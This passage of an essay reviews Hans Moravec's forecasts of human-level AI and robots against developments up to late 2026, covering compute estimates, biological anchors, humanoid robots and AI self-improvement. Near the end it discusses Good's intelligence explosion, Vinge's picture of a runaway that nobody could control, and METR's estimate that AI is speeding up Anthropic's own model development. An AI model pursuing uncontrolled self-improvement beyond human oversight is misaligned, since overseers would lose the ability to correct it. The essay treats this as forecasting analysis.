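Hanson also suspected that Moravec had picked his examples from fields where computing power was obviously the limit. Other researchers believed that their programs were limited by a lack of knowledge. The Cyc project in Texas, for instance, was writing down common sense by hand, and according to Moravec its staff expected to need more than 100 million sentences of logic. Language models avoided the need to write knowledge down by hand by learning from text that people had already written. In 2007 McCarthy still thought that programs understood language too poorly to learn much by reading.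 Hanson was right that knowledge was a separate bottleneck. Fast computers and text from the Internet both helped to remove it, but Moravec's cost curve covered only the computers.

Wlodzislaw Duch, a Polish researcher in computational intelligence, pointed out that a big Japanese AI project had promised enormous numbers of logical inferences per second and achieved little. He argued that a machine needed the right structure as well as speed, and that this structure would be much harder to find for the board game Go than for chess. Moravec replied that scale mattered more than most AI researchers believed. He said that nobody expects human intelligence from a mouse, whose brain is only about a thousand times smaller than a person's, yet researchers had been working with computers a hundred million times too weak.

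Go was a good test of this disagreement. McCarthy blamed the "scandalous weakness" of Go programs on the lack of a specific mechanism that people use, which is to divide the board into regions, analyse each one and then consider how they interact. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its designers had combined a search through possible moves with neural networks that learned from recorded games and self-play to judge positions, without programming in McCarthy's mechanism. Duch was right that Go needed more than speed, but the designers had to supply only a fairly general structure, and the networks learned much of the rest in training.

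Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist at Oxford, objected more fundamentally that human understanding is not computation, so no computer can reproduce it, however fast it runs. His argument starts from the work of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing, who proved in the 1930s that in some areas of mathematics no step-by-step procedure can solve every problem. Human mathematicians nevertheless solve problems in those areas, and Penrose inferred that they must be doing something a computer cannot. McCarthy replied that people can't solve every such problem either. A computer needs only to be as good as a mathematician, which Gödel's and Turing's proofs do not rule out.

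Penrose looked for the non-computational ingredient in microtubules, tiny tubes inside neurons. Duch objected that almost every kind of animal and plant cell has them, which makes it hard to explain why minds should depend on brains.

A mathematical result from 2026 strongly supports McCarthy's reply. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). Penrose could still be right that computers lack conscious understanding, but he had argued that this lack would show in mathematics, where a computer has now produced original work.

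### The fads that worked

Moravec was wrong about which software would turn computing power into intelligence. Neural networks were one of five "fads" he named in 1991, along with expert systems, the programming language Prolog, fuzzy logic and massive parallelism. In each case, he wrote, researchers from another area of computer science announced a solution, produced a few simple demonstrations and then got stuck on real problems. Two of the five are now the basis of AI, which runs neural networks on chips that do thousands of operations in parallel.

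Moravec was sceptical because he saw no need for computers to share the brain's handicap. A brain's parts are slow, so it has to use very many of them at once, while a computer has fast processors that can do one step after another. In 1998 he still considered control programs designed for particular situations "much superior for robots". He expected learning to become more important as computers grew more powerful, but he thought it would adjust the details of programs that people had designed.

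In April 2026 Moravec gave *New York* magazine his first interview in many years. According to Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, he was astonished that Geoffrey Hinton's ideas had led so suddenly to machines that could pass for human in conversation. Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, had worked on the same corridor as Moravec at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s. Moravec had thought Hinton was copying the outward form of a brain that nobody understood. He compared this to a cargo cult, in which people build bamboo control towers and hope that aeroplanes will land.

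The objection was reasonable and common. The journalist Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, admits that he too failed to grasp the power of Hinton's approach when he met him. But much the same objection applied to Moravec, who also expected machines to do a brain's work before anyone understood how brains did it. He thought engineers would get there by trial and error, with evolution as a rough guide, whereas in a neural network the computer does most of the trial and error.

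### Training compute

All this trial and error requires a great deal of computation, which Moravec's estimate of the brain left out because it covered only running compute. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in 2020, shows how large the difference can be. The model contains 175 billion adjustable numbers. To produce one token, which is a word or part of a word, a computer does about one multiplication and one addition for each number, or 350 billion operations in all. Training takes about three times as many operations per token, because the computer also has to work out how to change every number. OpenAI trained the model on 300 billion tokens:

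6 operations × 175 billion numbers × 300 billion tokens ≈ 3 × 10^23 operations

A computer running at 10^14 operations per second, Moravec's estimate for the brain, could in principle produce almost 300 tokens a second with this model. Training the model on the same computer would take about a century.

Moravec anticipated part of this. In 1998 he suggested that "big computers at the factory", perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one inside a robot, would do the training, and the manufacturer would then copy the results into every robot. Such a factory computer would run at 10^17 operations per second and could train GPT-3 in about five weeks. That is close for a guess made 22 years before GPT-3, though later models have needed much more training.

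Moravec did not apply this idea to his forecast dates. In the same article he asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to create one artificial human when millions of real ones were available, and he based his forecast on the year a machine's "brain" would cost $1,000. But a company that can copy a trained model can spread the cost over millions of customers, so it can spend far more than $20 million. David Villa, another participant in the 1998 discussion, urged such an investment. Moravec replied that it would take hundreds of millions of dollars at least, and that not enough people saw a need for it. His cost estimate was realistic, but he underestimated how badly companies would one day want the result.

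Training compute became so important because its effects were predictable. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, showed that a model's errors in predicting text fell smoothly as its size, training data and training computation increased. A company could then estimate how much a larger training run would improve a model before paying for it. This finding is the closest thing to a confirmation of Moravec's view that intelligence follows computing power, but training computation is not the quantity he plotted, and the finding holds only for software he had dismissed.

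### Did the 1988 book say 2010 or 2028?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist best known for warning about superhuman AI, has used Moravec as a cautionary tale. In an imaginary dialogue Yudkowsky wrote in 2021, Moravec announces that *Mind Children* forecasts human-level AI for about 2010. Critics replied that the 2010 date referred only to hardware.

The critics are right. In the disputed sentence, Moravec predicted only that a $10 million supercomputer would have the necessary speed before 2010, and gave no date for intelligence. According to his 2004 account, he had also concluded by the mid-1980s that nobody was likely to build a supercomputer for AI, so he had little reason to expect intelligence from the first one that was fast enough.

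The book's date for intelligence is less clear, but it is much later than 2010. One heading reads "Human equivalence in 40 years", which means 2028. Some readers think this refers to intelligent machines, and others to the computers they would need. Moravec also described a robot that would work beside people "in half a century", or about 2038. It would reason far better than a human, and sense and move about as well. On the fairest reading, he expected human-level machines from about 2028, and certainly by the late 2030s.

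Yudkowsky's underlying criticism doesn't depend on the date. He argued that the timing of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires given that knowledge. Moravec had a graph of available computing power but almost nothing on the other two. His 1978 essay would have been a better target, because in it he did suggest that human equivalence might be only a decade away.

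### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a much more elaborate forecast based on the same idea. Her report is usually called "biological anchors" because it uses quantities from biology to estimate how much computing AI would need. Like Moravec, she started with an estimate of how much computation the brain performs, but she then estimated how much it would take to train a system of about that size.

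One of her anchors was the computation a brain does during a human childhood, which is 10^24 operations if it does 10^15 per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Her highest anchor was the estimated computation in all the nervous systems that existed during the evolution of humans, about 10^41 operations. She placed several estimates between these, based on how much data neural networks need as they grow. She gave each anchor a weight and combined them with forecasts of chip prices, spending and improvements in software. She arrived at an even chance of AI capable of transforming the economy by about 2050.

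The childhood anchor was too low. Google's PaLM language model, released in 2022, was trained with more than 10^24 operations and was clearly not at the human level. But Cotra's overall date now looks too late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander (2026) credits her with foreseeing the importance of scale and the AI boom, but writes that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". He puts most current estimates between the late 2020s and the 2040s. In 2022, Cotra had already moved her estimate to about 2040.

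Alexander mainly blames Cotra's estimate of how fast better methods reduce the computing needed for a given result. She took it from the only study available at the time, and it was much too low. Some readers suspected that she would have adjusted something else if her model had produced a date that sounded too alarming. Alexander found little sign of this, though it's hard to rule out.

Moravec's cruder method may give the better date. He left out the computing needed for training, which made human-level AI look closer than it was. He also did not account for better methods reducing the computing that software needs, which made it look further away. Cotra corrected the first error but only partly corrected the second, and her date came out too late. If Moravec's dates prove right, it will be partly through luck, and he said much the same in the 2026 interview.

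### What AI can do in December 2026

AI now does some kinds of intellectual work better than almost any person. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof, found by AI, that a central theory of particle physics is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This solves half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics. A committee of outside experts accepted the proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). The same month, Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that one of its models, with no human input, had found a faster way to solve a basic logic problem. The method disproved an assumption behind many results in computer science. In November a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since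 1859.

Progress in software is easier to measure. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks and finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. This "time horizon" was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (2026), METR put it at up to 27 hours for public models and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in a little under two years. But a model that succeeds half the time cannot yet replace a reliable employee, and most of METR's tasks involve software and have answers that can be checked, whereas the work in many jobs is less clearly defined and harder to check.

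AI also still makes mistakes that people would not. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Kelly and colleagues at Google, collects 544 questions that are easy for people, each developed from a question that some model got wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86 percent when they had to be right every time across repeated attempts and slightly altered versions of a question. Almost three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which is consistent with Moravec's view that perception is hard for machines. Extra reasoning helped much less with these errors than with errors on text.

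By the definition used here, AI has not reached the human level even on purely intellectual work, because it can't yet do the full range of it as dependably as people can. But it is close enough that McCarthy's 2007 position no longer looks tenable as a practical guide. The field did need new ideas, including better ways to train neural networks and an architecture that made good use of parallel chips. Researchers found many of these by testing them on faster computers, though, and the ideas worked by using enormous amounts of computation. No one knows whether a human-level program could run at 1 MIPS, and few people are now trying to write one.

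### Verdicts on the dates

After 1988, Moravec gave several dates for human-level machines, and the verdicts on them differ. In the 1998 discussion he said he was happy to keep working patiently "towards AI around 2020". If he meant human-level AI, as the context suggests, that prediction failed. By 2009 he expected to need another 20 or 30 years, according to a passage quoted by Grace (2015), a researcher who studies AI forecasts.

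| Prediction | Date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988: "Human equivalence in 40 years" | 2028 | Not yet due |
| Moravec, 1995: robots as intelligent as people | 2040 | Not yet due |
| Moravec, 1995: fully conscious machines, in an abstract of Platt's interview | 2030 | Too vague to score |
| Moravec, 1998: "AI around 2020" | 2020 | Failed |
| Moravec, 2009: computers close the gap with the brain | 2029 to 2039 | Not yet due |
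| Warwick, 1999: computer brains with roughly human power | 2019 to 2029 | Too vague to score |

The prediction most people remember is Moravec's, reported by Platt, that robots would do every job better than people by 2040. It looks likely to come true for intellectual work, probably years early. But it also depends on physical skills, where progress has been slower.

Warwick's range is too vague to score because "power" could mean speed or intelligence. If he meant speed, the prediction held up by Moravec's estimate of the brain, since a graphics card reached 10^14 operations per second in 2025. Only large and expensive machines reach Bostrom's upper estimate of 10^17. If he meant intelligence, he has until 2029 to be proved right. Most AI researchers would have thought that date absurd in 1999, but it is now within the range that serious forecasters discuss.

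## Whether robots were the route to intelligence

Moravec expected machines to acquire abilities in roughly the order animals did, with seeing and moving first and abstract thought last. AI has developed in nearly the opposite order. Machines can now prove theorems that generations of mathematicians could not, while robots still struggle with housework. This fits Moravec's observation that perception and movement are harder for computers than reasoning, but it counts against the plan he based on it, which was to reach intelligence through robotics.

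### Moravec's paradox

Moravec put rough numbers on the paradox in 1991. He estimated that an average computer was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about level with people at chess and theorem-proving, and a million times worse at seeing, moving and everyday common sense. William Shanks had spent several years calculating 707 digits of pi by hand, finishing in 1873, and got every digit past the 527th wrong. In 1989 a new computer produced more than a billion digits in a few months of testing. Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized machines that played chess as well as the world's top 100 players if someone typed in the moves, but roboticists could build only a complicated, unreliable machine for moving the pieces.

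Moravec's evolutionary explanation also covers why people are slow at arithmetic. Human ancestors had to see and move well to survive, but never had to multiply long numbers. A person doing sums therefore uses brain tissue that evolved for other purposes, and takes minutes over a calculation that Moravec thought a few hundred suitably rewired neurons could finish in milliseconds. It is easier for a machine to beat this improvised arithmetic than to match human eyesight, which evolution has highly refined. People overlook the difference because almost everyone can see and walk, while few can play chess well.

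Older abilities aren't always harder to program, so evolution can't be the whole explanation. Recognising objects is an ancient skill, yet by 2015 neural networks had passed a trained person's score on ImageNet, a test of sorting photographs into a thousand categories. In 2021, language models still got many primary-school arithmetic problems wrong. The supply of examples explains this order better than evolution does. The Internet had millions of photographs and trillions of words, but no comparable record of the forces and finger movements involved in washing a pan. There is also a selection effect, because researchers remark on tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse, and tend to ignore the many tasks that are easy or hard for both.

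### Building from the bottom up

Moravec concluded from the paradox that engineers should build perception and movement first, since he saw reasoning as a thin, recent layer on top of them. He also argued that the reasoning programs of 1991 worked from small amounts of clean information that people had prepared, and could not use the large amounts of noisy data from a camera. A robot that already made sense of its surroundings could give a reasoning program clean facts, such as that the knife is on the countertop. He expected conventional AI researchers to go on perfecting reasoning separately until someone combined their programs with such robots.

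His plan had four ten-year stages, which he illustrated with a robot cooking beef Stroganoff. The first stage, from 2000 to 2010, would bring the first universal robots, mass-produced machines that could run programs for many physical jobs. They would follow fixed instructions in order. They would have two or more arms, and wheels with about a metre of vertical travel for climbing stairs. A billion operations per second would give them roughly the brainpower of a reptile and "the personality of a washing machine". They would clean bathrooms, tune up a particular model of car and cook from fresh ingredients. But if such a robot banged its elbow on a cabinet while chopping beef, it would keep banging it until the owner moved the robot or the software company fixed the program.

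Robots of the 2010s would learn from reward. For each step, their programs would list weighted alternatives, such as chopping with the right or left hand. Each collision would set off a "pain" program, and after enough collisions the robot would switch hands. An owner could also train it by saying "good" or "bad".

Moravec expected robots in the 2020s to rehearse a task such as cooking many times in an internal simulation of the kitchen, adjusting their weights after each simulated collision as if it had been real. He thought good simulators would take a large community of patient researchers to build, because the software would need to include what people know without thinking, such as how hard to turn a tap. Finally, between 2030 and 2040, engineers would add a reasoning program and get a machine "with most of the abilities of a human being".

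Roboticists now use both of the middle methods, but mostly in laboratories and factories before a robot starts work. In 2019 OpenAI used reinforcement learning in simulation to train a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. The program accumulated the equivalent of about 13,000 years of practice, while engineers kept varying the simulated cube's size, weight and friction so that the skill would transfer to a real one. An ordinary program handled the easier task of working out which faces to turn. The real hand succeeded about 60 percent of the time, and 20 percent of the time from the hardest starting positions. Moravec had predicted this kind of rehearsal, and it came slightly earlier than he expected. But he expected it in robots that could already do most household chores, and OpenAI's hand could do almost nothing except turn a cube.

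### How the dates moved

Moravec restated his timetable often. The 1995 dates below come from Platt's interview, and the later ones from Moravec's own writing, including a talk, *Robots* (Moravec, 2000), and an encyclopedia article, *robotics* (Moravec, 2003).

| Year of statement | First universal robots | Robots with human abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 2000 to 2010 | 2030 to 2040 |
| 1995 | Around 2010 | Around 2040 |
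| 1999 | Perhaps 2010 | 2040 |
| 2000 | "Sometime after 2010" in the summary, 2020 in the slides | By mid-century |
| 2003 | Perhaps around 2020 | Before mid-century |

Over twelve years, Moravec pushed back his date for the first universal robot by at least a decade, and the end date of his timetable by about as much. The interval between them stayed at around 30 years. In 2003 he justified this interval in two ways. First, a human brain is 100,000 times as large as a guppy's, and he thought the best robots of the day were about as clever as a guppy. A 100,000-fold gain takes about 17 doublings, or 17 to 33 years if computing power doubles every one or two years. Second, evolution took about 200 million years to get from the first nervous systems to brains like a guppy's, and robots had made the same progress in about 20 years. At that pace, the remaining 350 million years of evolution would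 take robots 35 years. Neither calculation depends on how well robots were doing at chores, so when the first stage was late, he could move the whole timetable back without changing the interval.

In another version of the 2000 talk, Moravec added an intermediate step for 2015: a utility robot with arms, several programs and perhaps the skills of a frog. He also kept raising his estimate of the computing power the first universal robot would need, from 1 billion operations per second in 1991 to 5 billion in 1999 and tens of billions in 2000.

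No robot on sale in 2010 or 2020 could do most simple chores, so the prediction of a first universal robot failed for both dates. The phrase "sometime after 2010" is too vague to score. Moravec's dates for robots with human abilities have not yet arrived.

### Warwick's cat and de Garis's kitten

Warwick also measured progress in animals, but he expected much faster progress, forecasting robots with the intelligence of a cat within five years. Even counting from the end of the 1990s, those five years were over by 2005. The best-known home robot of that period was the Roomba, a vacuum cleaner that found its way around a room by bumping into things. Moravec credited it with "a fraction of the wits of a beetle". Warwick's prediction failed on any reasonable reading of "the intelligence of a cat", though that is a loose standard.

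Moravec's own method would have ruled out the forecast. A cat's brain has a volume of about 30 cubic centimetres, a fiftieth of a person's, which on his scale means about 2 trillion operations per second. The 1999 laptop he used as an example performed 500 million. Closing that gap takes 12 doublings, but even the fastest pace he had measured, one doubling a year, would have produced only five in five years.

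De Garis also had a cat-sized target, a robot kitten, and had promised a billion artificial neurons by 2001. His laboratory in Kyoto received the first brain-building machine in 1999. The machine could evolve individual networks, but the group missed the billion-neuron target and never assembled the networks into a brain that could control a kitten. ATR ended the project when it closed the laboratory in February 2001. Starlab, the Brussels laboratory de Garis had joined, went bankrupt the same year. He announced a second-generation machine in Utah and won a grant of 3 million yuan in China in 2008 for another artificial brain, then retired in 2010.

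Igor Aleksander, a neural network researcher at Imperial College London, had objected that the small size of networks was not why intelligence remained a puzzle. Later events favour de Garis on this point, because much larger networks have done things that small ones could not. The problem was his method, artificial evolution, which relies on random changes, nearly all of them harmful. Training a language model involves calculating whether raising or lowering each number in the network would reduce the error, so billions of numbers can be improved at once. De Garis also relied on human designers to connect his small networks, which they had no theory of how to do, whereas modern training adjusts the whole network together.

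### Vacuum cleaners and warehouse robots

The robot vacuum cleaner is Moravec's best robotics prediction. In a 2000 talk, he described a small machine that would map a home, plan its own routes, recharge itself and empty its dustbag into a larger container, working unattended for months. He predicted it for 2010 in his slides. In 2018, iRobot, the maker of the Roomba, began selling a vacuum that could both map a home and empty itself, about eight years later than predicted. In 1999, Moravec had also imagined an extendable brush. *This Robot Vacuum Has a Brush and Mop Pad* (Davis, 2026) describes a self-emptying model whose side brush extends almost five inches. It costs $1,300, well below the $1,000 Moravec had in mind in 1999 when that figure is adjusted for inflation.

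According to Huxiu, Moravec says his Roborock, the latest in a long series of robot vacuums, is the first to do what he hoped for in the 1980s.

The robot vacuum market has grown more slowly than the industry expected. In 2003 the German manufacturer Kärcher expected robots to make up a third of home vacuum cleaner sales before 2010. In July 2026 Hamilton was still asking manufacturers why the machines had not become mainstream, in *'The trend towards automated, hands-free household cleaning is inevitable,' says Dreame exec*. Davis complained in *Dyson's Latest Robovac Is Ideal for People Who Don't Care About Mop-Bots* (2026) that some models cost nearly $2,000 and still fail at basic cleaning.

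Moravec expected vacuums to lead to cleaning robots with arms, which would then lead to universal robots. Manufacturers have taken the first step. Roborock began selling a vacuum with an arm for picking up socks in 2025, and TechRadar's *I took a deep dive into the future of robot vacuums* covers plans ranging from added limbs to humanoid helpers. But most companies building humanoids did not grow out of the vacuum business, and iRobot went bankrupt.

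In 1999 Moravec complained that only about 10,000 mobile robots were at work in the world. Most followed buried wires and others relied on markers, so customers needed specialists to change a route. He wanted robots that could find their own way, and his company Seegrid sells driverless industrial vehicles that do. But the largest fleet, Amazon's, grew out of the approach he wanted to replace. Amazon announced its millionth warehouse robot in 2025, and many of its robots carry shelves around a fenced-off floor, reading coded stickers to track their position. Because Amazon could design the building around the robots, the ability to navigate independently was much less valuable.

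### Humanoids

Humanoid robots, which have two arms and usually two legs, are the closest to Moravec's universal robot. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 of them in 2025. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, most of which repeat a narrow set of movements.

Some humanoids have done useful work. Agility Robotics reported in November 2025 that its Digit robots had moved more than 100,000 containers at a warehouse in Georgia. The same month Figure, another American company, reported that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina and placed over 99 percent of them correctly. Both reports use the companies' own figures and describe robots doing one job in one place. Robots do much worse at varied work. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition organised mainly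 by researchers at Stanford, set simulated robots 50 household chores. The winning program scored 26 percent, including partial credit for chores it didn't finish.

Long chores are hard partly because the chance of an error grows with each step. A robot that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will complete a 20-step chore on only 36 percent of attempts (0.95^20). At 99 percent per step, it will complete 82 percent. Moravec found in the 1990s that customers wanted a robot to run for six months without trouble. A robot that performs 1,000 steps a day would need to fail less than once in about 260,000 steps to have an even chance of meeting that standard.

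Manufacturers are cautious about home robots. In an August 2026 story on Fortune's *Home robots* page, the head of a company known for backflipping robots says robots are still years from a "ChatGPT moment". Another story on the page describes a $20,000 humanoid that unloads dishwashers and waters plants but still needs help. *'I do want a robot to lift my dad'* (Shao, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hurst, who co-founded Agility, said robots were 20 to 30 years away from doing household chores. That would be between 2046 and 2056, at least a quarter of a century after Moravec's last date for the first universal robot.

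A lack of computing power can no longer explain the delay. NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, a computer for robots that went on sale in 2025, performs up to 2,070 trillion operations per second on low-precision numbers. Taken at face value, that is about 20 times Moravec's estimate for a human brain and 400,000 times what he said in 1999 a universal robot would need. He also said that year that it would count against his theory if robots with the computing power of a whole brain still could not reproduce some animal skills. Robotics is now roughly in that position, but has been for only a year or two. The shortage of training data seems a likelier cause of the delay than some ability that brains have and computers cannot.

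### Language models with hands

Roboticists increasingly begin with a model that already understands language and then teach it to move. For the 2023 model RT-2, for example, Google DeepMind's engineers started with a network that had learned from web pages to describe pictures and answer questions about them. They wrote each movement of a robot arm as a short row of whole numbers specifying how far to move and turn the hand in each direction and how far to close the gripper. They then trained the network on recordings of people steering robots through kitchen tasks, mixed with more web material, so it learned to produce movements the same way it produced words. The trained network takes a camera picture and an instruction, outputs one row of numbers, and repeats the process a few times a second.

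RT-2 succeeded in 62 percent of tests with objects and surroundings missing from the robot recordings, compared with 32 percent for its predecessor, which lacked the web training. When asked to pick up an extinct animal, RT-2 chose a toy dinosaur. But the web training taught it no new movements, so it could only apply the ones in its recordings to new objects.

Moravec wanted perception and movement to supply the facts that a reasoning program would need. RT-2's engineers did the reverse, using knowledge from text and pictures to make up for limited experience with physical objects. They found that this knowledge helped the robot choose actions much more than carry them out. The result fits Moravec's paradox well, although it came from a different approach from his.

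Chatbots show a related weakness in visual perception, which accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*. That figure partly reflects how many questions involved pictures, so it doesn't mean that models misread most images. Twelve representative models scored at least 98.5 percent when one success in four attempts was enough, but between 18.6 and 92.4 percent when all four had to succeed. A robot in a kitchen needs to succeed consistently, as in the stricter measure.

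*HumanSightBench* (2026) also tested eight models on 2,876 visual questions that people had shown they could solve. The best model found the right answer within three tries for 65.6 percent of them. Meanwhile, according to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*, a review of AI in 2025, leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions written to be hard for AI. Answering questions about still pictures is very different from controlling a robot, but the contrast between these results is the one Moravec drew in 1991 between playing chess and picking up the pieces.

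### Rodney Brooks and the need for a body

Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist who co-founded iRobot, agreed with Moravec that intelligence should start with simple creatures in the real world, but he thought a robot could do without the internal simulation that Moravec wanted for the 2020s. *Quote of the day by iRobot co-founder Rodney Brooks* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) revisits his maxim, "The world is its own best model". A map inside a robot can be wrong or out of date, so Brooks proposed that the robot should keep looking at its surroundings instead. From the mid-1980s he built robots out of many small programs, each of which connected sensors directly to motors and produced one behaviour, such as avoiding an obstacle or heading for a goal.

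Moravec accepted that many insects seem to work this way, but he objected that such robots behave erratically whenever something briefly misleads their sensors, which is tolerable in a toy but dangerous in a large machine. He also objected that the method offers no direct way to specify the long series of actions that factory and household robots are meant to perform. Robot vacuum cleaners proved him partly right. The early Roomba worked without a map, but later models, including iRobot's own, use one. RT-2 is closer to Brooks's approach, since it turns images into movements without any map designed by its engineers, although the network may have learned something like one.

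Brooks is now among the best-known sceptics about humanoids. He called Elon Musk's plans for humanoid assistants "pure fantasy thinking" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot*). His main technical objection is that human dexterity depends on touch. A hand contains thousands of touch sensors, while companies have been training robots largely on video, which doesn't record pressure or slipping. Supporters of humanoids can answer that a person steering a robot remotely, with cameras and little or no sense of touch, can already make it fold laundry. That shows the robot's body is good enough for some chores, but it doesn't fully answer Brooks, because the operator has a lifetime's knowledge of how cloth feels, which the robot would still have to acquire.

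Around 1990 Brooks also claimed more generally that a machine's intelligence has to be grounded in physical contact with the world, and that reasoning comes fairly easily afterwards. Language models learned mathematics and programming without any such contact. Someone defending Brooks could say that the models got it indirectly, since people with eyes and hands wrote the text they learned from. The argument has some merit, but a company that can get the benefit of a body by training on text does not need to build robots first.

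Moravec made the more modest prediction that robotics would bring "the fastest progress on the hardest problems". He never said it was the only route. His prediction was wrong for intellectual work, where disembodied neural networks got much further, much sooner. Physical work requires robots by definition, and Moravec's standard for human-level machines included it. He told Platt that by about 2040 there would be no job people could do better than robots. If Hurst is right about household chores, that prediction will fail because people will still do them better.

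## Whether machines would improve themselves

AI research consists mostly of writing programs, running experiments on large computers and deciding what to try next, so the slow progress of robots has not held it back. Self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, has begun before machines can do the full range of human work, the reverse of the order Moravec expected.

Writers on self-improvement have made three claims that are easy to confuse:

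- Copying: once one machine has learned a skill, others can have it at once.
- Automated research: machines do the work of designing better machines.
- Runaway: each generation of machines designs the next one faster, without limit.

Copying is the most modest of the predicted kinds of self-improvement. Warwick demonstrated a version of it when his robot in Reading trained another in Buffalo. Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, expected the universal robots of 2000 to 2010 to get many of their programs over fast networks. Those robots never appeared, but by 2010 people were downloading programs to their phones this way, and a company can now load one trained neural network onto thousands of computers. Networks with different designs can't exchange their learned numbers, so engineers have to train one on examples that the other produces.

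Copying a model creates no new skills, but it matters a great deal for automated research. A company that trains one model to do a researcher's job can run as many copies of it as its chips allow.

### Good's argument and Vinge's date

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one did.

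He also didn't show how long each step would take. Suppose each generation does research twice as fast as the one before, and the first needs 12 months to design its successor. If every improvement takes the same amount of work, which Good gave no reason to expect, the next generations need 6 months, 3 months and so on, and the whole infinite series takes two years. If each improvement takes twice as much work as the last, every generation needs 12 months and progress is steady. If each takes three times as much, the intervals lengthen to 18 months and then 27.

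In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) drew an analogy with evolution. Natural selection has to test every change in the real world, whereas people can imagine the consequences of an action and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that machines able to run such simulations much faster than people would leap as far beyond us as we had beyond natural selection. He expected them to create more intelligent machines "on a still-shorter time scale", in an exponential runaway that nobody could control. The analogy suggests that a big jump in speed is possible, but it doesn't show that one jump leads to another.

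Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years, by 2023. He based this date largely on the steady growth of computer hardware, for which he cited Moravec. Because the journalist Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such predictions for thirty years, Vinge added that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

He also said that if he was wrong, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody would be able to automate the increasingly complicated work of designing chips. Progress in computing per dollar slowed after the 1990s, but it did not level off.

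Moravec gave the latest date and the most concrete prediction. His fourth-generation robots, due between 2030 and 2040, would turn a general goal such as "earn a living" or "make a smarter robot" into a detailed program. He expected that by 2025 factory supercomputers would write complicated programs for robots from a stated goal. By then AI agents were turning plain descriptions into working software, but they used language models instead of the theorem provers he had expected, and the robots he had in mind did not exist.

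### What the unautomated steps allow

I. J. Good's argument for self-improving machines assumed a machine that could do every kind of intellectual work. AI has instead taken over some research tasks before others, and the tasks still left to people limit how much it can speed up research.

Suppose an improvement to a model takes 100 days, with 50 spent on programming and 50 on choosing ideas, waiting for experiments and interpreting the results. If AI makes the programming ten times faster, the project takes 55 days, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant programming would leave the other 50 days of work, so research could at most double in speed. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has applied the same reasoning to Anthropic, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

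In general, if AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole project goes faster by this factor:

1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

If AI speeds up 80 percent of the work tenfold, research as a whole goes 3.6 times as fast, and at 95 percent it goes 6.9 times as fast. The gains therefore grow quickly as AI takes over the last few steps. Researchers can also speed up research further by working differently, for example by testing ten ideas at once because the code for each takes almost no effort to write, but they still need chips to run the tests.

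### The evidence from Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is speeding up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between August and October, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

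METR compared the rate of progress since October 2025 with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. It measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale.

| Comparison | New rate as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
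| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI now accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, but that other factors probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

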